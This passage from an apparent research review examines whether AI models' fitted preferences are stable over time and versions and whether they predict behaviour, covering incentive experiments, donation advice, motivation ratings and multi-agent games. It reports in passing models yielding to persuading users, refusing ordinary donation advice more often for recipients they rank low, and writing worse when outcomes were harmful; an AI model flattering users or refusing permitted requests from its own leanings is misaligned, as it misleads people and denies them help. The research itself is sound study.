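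The same models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million, each paying either half or one and a half times the average. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average to avoid the gamble. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept 10% less at $10 and 24% less at $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues call this inconsistency across stakes, but a single utility function can produce it if risk aversion grows with the amounts. The power function x^r can't, because the percentage discount it predicts depends only on the ratio of the prizes, which was the same at every stake. An analyst who fitted r separately at each stake would get different values and might wrongly conclude that the preferences were unstable, when the formula was badly chosen.

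### Asking again later

People's risk attitudes are only moderately stable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a study in Basel and Berlin in which the correlation between answers given six months apart was 0.57. The correlation averaged 0.68 for measures in which people state their own willingness to take risks. If preferences are fixed, a correlation of 0.57 means lasting differences between people account for 57% of the variation in their answers, and noise accounts for the rest. But a second answer can differ for good reasons, such as a loss of income. Among US households asked in 2007 and again in 2009, after the financial crisis, some of the change in answers was probably real rather than noise.

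A changed answer can also mean that there was no preference in the first place. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the people whose ratings developers use to train models, proposes different diagnoses for different kinds of inconsistency. A rater who later answers the same question differently may have no real attitude. If her answer changes with the wording, she may be constructing a preference on the spot, and if it changes with the order, she may be taking shortcuts. These diagnoses are only suggestive, since a person's attitude can change over time.

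Retesting a model many times can help separate noise from change. Independent noise makes answers a day apart differ as much as answers a month apart, while gradual change makes the difference grow with the gap. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. These scores are judgments about policy rather than choices between options, but few other studies retest models this often.

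Two same-day scores from a Claude or Gemini configuration differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. The average difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between scores from consecutive days. Vasilyev attributes this increase mostly to the order of the 40 items, which changed each day but stayed the same within a day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by another 0.06 to 0.14 points, so reordering the items apparently affected scores at least as much as those 24 days did.

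A language model with fixed weights doesn't change between sessions, so any change over time has to come from the prompt, from material the model looks up, or from the provider's systems. Vasilyev found three sudden shifts that were barely visible, if at all, in the chat interface. Mistral's scores changed in the middle of the month, when its system changed. Claude Sonnet 5's scores changed on exactly the six days when it reported a later knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor came out. Pooling the month's answers would have mixed these periods.

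*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) is closer to the retests that economists run on people. It reports the same shopping experiment in early August and late September 2025, with a choice model fitted each time. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did not change significantly. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more inclined to pick products in the top row, which is a change in position bias.

New versions can bring larger changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measures, in standard deviations, how much an elite education raises the amount of money a model decides to invest. The effect was 0.23 for one version of Mistral Large in September 2025 and 0.51 for its successor a year later. When the researchers repeated the test on the successor after five weeks, they got 0.57. New versions of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek also differed significantly from their predecessors.

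The same audit ran only two sessions per model, too few to estimate how much ordinary runs differ. GPT-5.6 Sol's result changed within five weeks, but the effect had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. *Auditing a Moving Target* therefore treats the five-week change as instability rather than drift. This interpretation is uncertain, because the change within the run was not significant after correction for the 32 exploratory tests.

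According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable over about four months and two versions. The review nevertheless warns that reliability has to be tested again with each new version, because the new version may behave differently.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked how the positions that models take on topics such as abortion changed across stages of training. The models acquired these positions in supervised fine-tuning, when they learn to imitate example answers. Further training on human preferences between answers changed the positions little, across two popular datasets and three training methods. Other data could have a larger effect, as when Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to have a chosen risk attitude.

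Evidence about long conversations is limited, and most of it measures something other than stable preferences. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models kept the same position through all five turns in only 31.5% of 289 conversations. But simulated users were arguing with them, and a model that yields to an argument may have changed its mind or may just be agreeing with the user. *Drift No More?* (2025) finds that models' departures from a user's instructions level off instead of continuing to grow, and that reminders reduce them. This measures how well models keep to someone else's goals, which they could continue to do while their own preferences changed. Mazeika and colleagues asked neutral questions after long software-engineering tasks, but the high correlations they found are only a coarse check. A more direct test would give a model the same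 neutral choices at intervals during many long conversations, and compare how well the choices are fitted by one set of parameters for all the intervals and by a separate set for each.

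## Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour

Nearly all the choices in these experiments are answers to a direct question about what the model prefers. Even Mazeika and colleagues' open questions asked the model to name its choice. If a fitted utility describes a motive, that motive should also affect the model's work when nobody is asking about its preferences. People often work harder for a reward they want, so one test is to promise a model an outcome it ranks highly and see whether its work improves.

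Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran this test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate Thurstonian utility scale for each model and domain. The scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case. The outcomes about saving lives included numbers, which made those choices easier to predict, since always picking the larger group would get many pairs right. Accuracy was lowest for policies, which had no numbers, but still averaged 92.1%.

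### Better outcomes, same essays

The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one, for example, the sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas if the model wrote the best essay on replacing street parking with bike lanes.

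Every task appeared in two versions that differed only in the promised outcome, which came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. The average utility gap between the two outcomes was 2.18. If their variances sum to 1, a Thurstonian chooser would pick the higher-utility outcome 98.5% of the time with that gap. Three other language models compared the texts written for the two versions, in both orders and without seeing the promised outcomes, and could declare a tie.

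The table shows how often the judges preferred the text from the first prompt, leaving out ties. The other rows come from checks on whether anything in the prompt could change the quality of the writing.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Call for maximum effort | No such call | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
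| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-ranked outcome made no significant difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the call for effort improved the writing in 25 of them. The result for individual combinations is weak evidence because the judges declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 pairs, leaving about 138 decided pairs per combination. After correction for multiple tests, the high-ranked side would have needed to win roughly 64% of these for the difference to be significant. The overall interval is more informative because it makes an average win rate above 54% unlikely.

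Grant abstracts came closest to showing an effect. The high-ranked side won 53.8% of decided pairs, but this difference was not significant. Its abstracts were also about five words longer, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of features tested. By comparison, the call for effort made grant abstracts 14 words longer and incident reports 66 words longer.

### Three explanations for the missing effect

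Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the utilities describe how models answer preference questions but do not act as incentives. The utilities could still reflect a motive if the models did not believe the offer or were already trying as hard as they could.

The harmful outcomes, such as funding for research on bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups, help to test these explanations. After Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals, the texts written for harmful outcomes were worse than those written with no stated outcome. The models therefore process the promised outcome, although the essay prompt told them to focus solely on the topic. If they ignored it completely because they didn't believe it, the harmful outcomes should have had no effect either.

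But a model can react to an offer without believing it. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and a mention of bioweapons may trigger this caution even in an obvious fiction. A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the experiment, suggests that the models can probably tell that the scenario is fake. According to the reply, models that reasoned before writing seldom expressed suspicion in their reasoning and much more often took the offer at face value. The high-ranked outcomes didn't improve these essays either. This makes disbelief a less likely explanation, although the other three tasks had no version with reasoning.

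The main evidence against the idea that models always do their best is the effect of the call for effort. Adding it to a prompt improved the texts, even though the promised outcome, a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital, stayed the same. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes were no better than those from the hospital prompt without the call, winning 48.6% of comparisons. The models could therefore have written better texts, but the high-ranked outcomes did not lead them to do so. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen these tasks because a call for effort could improve the results. On standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, even a strong call had not raised scores, so those tests could not have shown whether a model was trying harder.

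A more specific version of this explanation is harder to dismiss. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by q and costs the model c. The effort is worthwhile if

q × [u(outcome) − u(nothing)] > c.

If effort has no negative utility for the model, it should do its best for any outcome that is better than nothing happening, and hold back for any outcome that is worse. Essays written to save one cockroach would then be as good as essays written to save 1,000 people, and essays written to fund bioweapons would be worse, which matches the results. The fitted scale cannot show which outcomes are better than nothing happening, because its zero is arbitrary. In the three life-saving domains, even the lowest-ranked outcomes were presumably good.

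Several models ranked a nationwide abortion ban and a broader death penalty near the bottom. Zhou and Ackerman sorted the pairs by utility gap and found that the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time in the tenth with the largest gaps. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that this result came entirely from policies, apparently because the writing for low-ranked policies was worse. The writing for high-ranked policies was no better than the writing for unspecified outcomes. The result may be due to chance, since this was one group out of ten and there was no general trend.

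The explanation that effort is no burden to models must also account for why the call for effort improved their texts. A model that was already doing its best could improve only if the call helped it work out what the judges wanted. This is possible because the call led to longer texts with rarer words, and the judges tended to favour both. But the simpler reading is that models write an adequate text by default, and that an instruction changes this while the prospect of a good outcome does not.

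A harmful outcome could also lower the quality of a model's writing even if the model has no motive to prevent it, so the result is compatible with the view that the fitted utilities are not motives. Zhou and Ackerman didn't measure the models' utilities for the harmful outcomes, and they compared those outcomes only with no outcome. A better test would be to tell the model that the winning essay will stop the bioweapons research. If the writing still gets worse, the words are causing the effect, whereas an improvement would mean that the model is responding to the consequence.

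The result is also weaker evidence against a motive if people would behave the same way. Someone may sincerely prefer saving 1,000 strangers to saving one, and still write no better an essay to save the 1,000. Zhou and Ackerman had no human participants, so their experiment cannot show whether the models differ from people in this way. They also did not test the most capable models, because of the cost.

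### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

Preferences can affect behaviour more directly through advice, because the model doesn't have to work harder for them to matter. Slama, Souly and colleagues tested this route in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), using five leading models from two companies, which they do not name. The models compared 72 potential donation recipients, two at a time. Slama and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. These scores closely matched the models' direct rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

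In separate sessions, a simulated user had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two recipients to give it to. The scores from this advice correlated with the preference scores at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the amounts correlated with the preference scores at 0.80 to 0.91.

These high correlations are less surprising given that the preference question was which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world". A model that advises donors to choose the most effective recipient will give nearly the same answer when asked for donation advice. The correlations therefore show that the model's judgments about impact carry over to its advice, but they would look the same if the model had no wish for any recipient to get the money. The advice could still direct real donations.

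The refusals are stronger evidence of an effect beyond the original question, because the prompt asked only for advice. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. This doesn't establish that a low ranking causes refusals, because a recipient's being controversial might cause both.

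To test whether preferences affect performance, Slama and colleagues had the user promise to donate a $1,000 prize to a particular recipient if the model answered a reading question correctly. For two models, accuracy rose with the recipient's preference score, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third model showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction, significant in only one of two question sets, and the other two showed no relationship.

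Even the correlation of 0.64 reflects a tiny effect. Accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred. The correlation is high because averaging each recipient's accuracy over 9,427 questions makes very small differences detectable. On longer tasks that required tools or computer-security skills, the recipient made no significant difference for any model. These tests used only ten recipients per model and 69 tasks, so they could have missed a small effect.

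Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a user needs a correct answer. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that are strong enough to produce a ranking but too shallow to affect performance. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, promised harmful outcomes did affect the work, so helpfulness doesn't always prevent such effects, but those outcomes were far more extreme than a donation to an unpopular recipient.

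Another experiment, with older models, seems to show that models do have motives. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. When models later chose between two tasks, they had rated the task they consistently chose 12 points higher on average than the other. Each model's ratings also correlated at about 0.33 with another model's assessment of its work.

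This evidence compares different tasks, so a model's motivation rating may only reflect how well it can do each one. A model that reports little motivation to count to a billion would also do it badly. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* makes this objection and notes that Zhou and Ackerman kept the task constant. Nahum and colleagues also did so when they added a promise of $1,000 to the prompt. The promise raised reported motivation, but motivating prompts like this one did not consistently improve performance. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference did lower performance, but that prompt also said there was no point in trying hard, which a model could take as an instruction.

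### Stated principles and choices in context

A fitted utility may also fail to predict choices when the questions move from general principles to specific cases. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models about 23 general principles and then had them choose in specific scenarios. It worded each question about a principle in ten ways and compared how often a model endorsed the principle with how often the model's choices followed it. The average difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's choices were completely opposed to its stated principle.

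Part of the average difference could be noise. Gu and colleagues ignored the direction of each difference, so chance differences do not cancel out. If a model answered at random, two sets of ten answers would differ by about 18 points on average. Some pairs also compare different things. One general question is whether people value looks above money in a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and has to choose between two women. A model could correctly describe what most people want and still choose differently as Peter.

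Other pairs test consistency more fairly. A model that approves of sacrificing one person to save five, on the principle of saving the most lives, should also choose to swerve a car to hit two people instead of five. But the scenarios are still hypothetical, so an answer that conflicts with the stated principle does not show what the model would do in a real task.

### Utilities that carry over between games

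*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested predictions in games where several goals conflict. Three open models played a public goods game, a game about avoiding a shared loss and a game about managing a shared resource. The utility function had weights for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Abels and colleagues estimated these weights from the games and, separately, from 15 choice tasks that measure the same concerns outside the games. Ten of these tasks were established, and the researchers designed the other five.

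In the public goods game, a player might give up one token so that it and its partner each receive 0.6. If the player cares only about the two payoffs, and puts weight θ on its partner's and 1 − θ on its own, contributing is worthwhile when 0.6θ is greater than 0.4(1 − θ), that is, when θ is above 0.4. If the estimate of θ from the choice tasks is 0.3 but the true value in the game is 0.5, the fitted model predicts that the player will contribute nothing when it would actually contribute everything.

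A low contribution can also come from short-sightedness. Besides logistic Fechner noise and trembles, the theory of error therefore includes a tendency to repeat the last action, a discount on later rewards and a chance of looking only one step ahead. Abels and colleagues estimated these together with the preferences, so that a planning mistake would be less likely to look like selfishness.

The preferences estimated from the choice tasks did not consistently predict how the AI systems played the games, but a model fitted to one game had some success in predicting play in the others. The systems played most of the games under instructions to hold certain values, so some of this success may come from following the same instruction in each game. The choice tasks used the same instructions, however, so instruction-following alone does not explain why preferences estimated from those tasks predicted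 play less well. The games are also more similar to each other than to the choice tasks, which may help explain the difference. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that the broad traits measured by personality questionnaires predict specific behaviour only weakly, even in people.

Preference rankings have therefore been shown to predict mostly further choices and advice, along with refusals to give advice. They have not reliably predicted how well a model works for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman infer that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable for dangers that depend on a model working towards a goal of its own, at least for the models they tested. But if a model helps a charity divide its budget, its advice could favour one country's patients over another's even if the model has no motive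 to do so.
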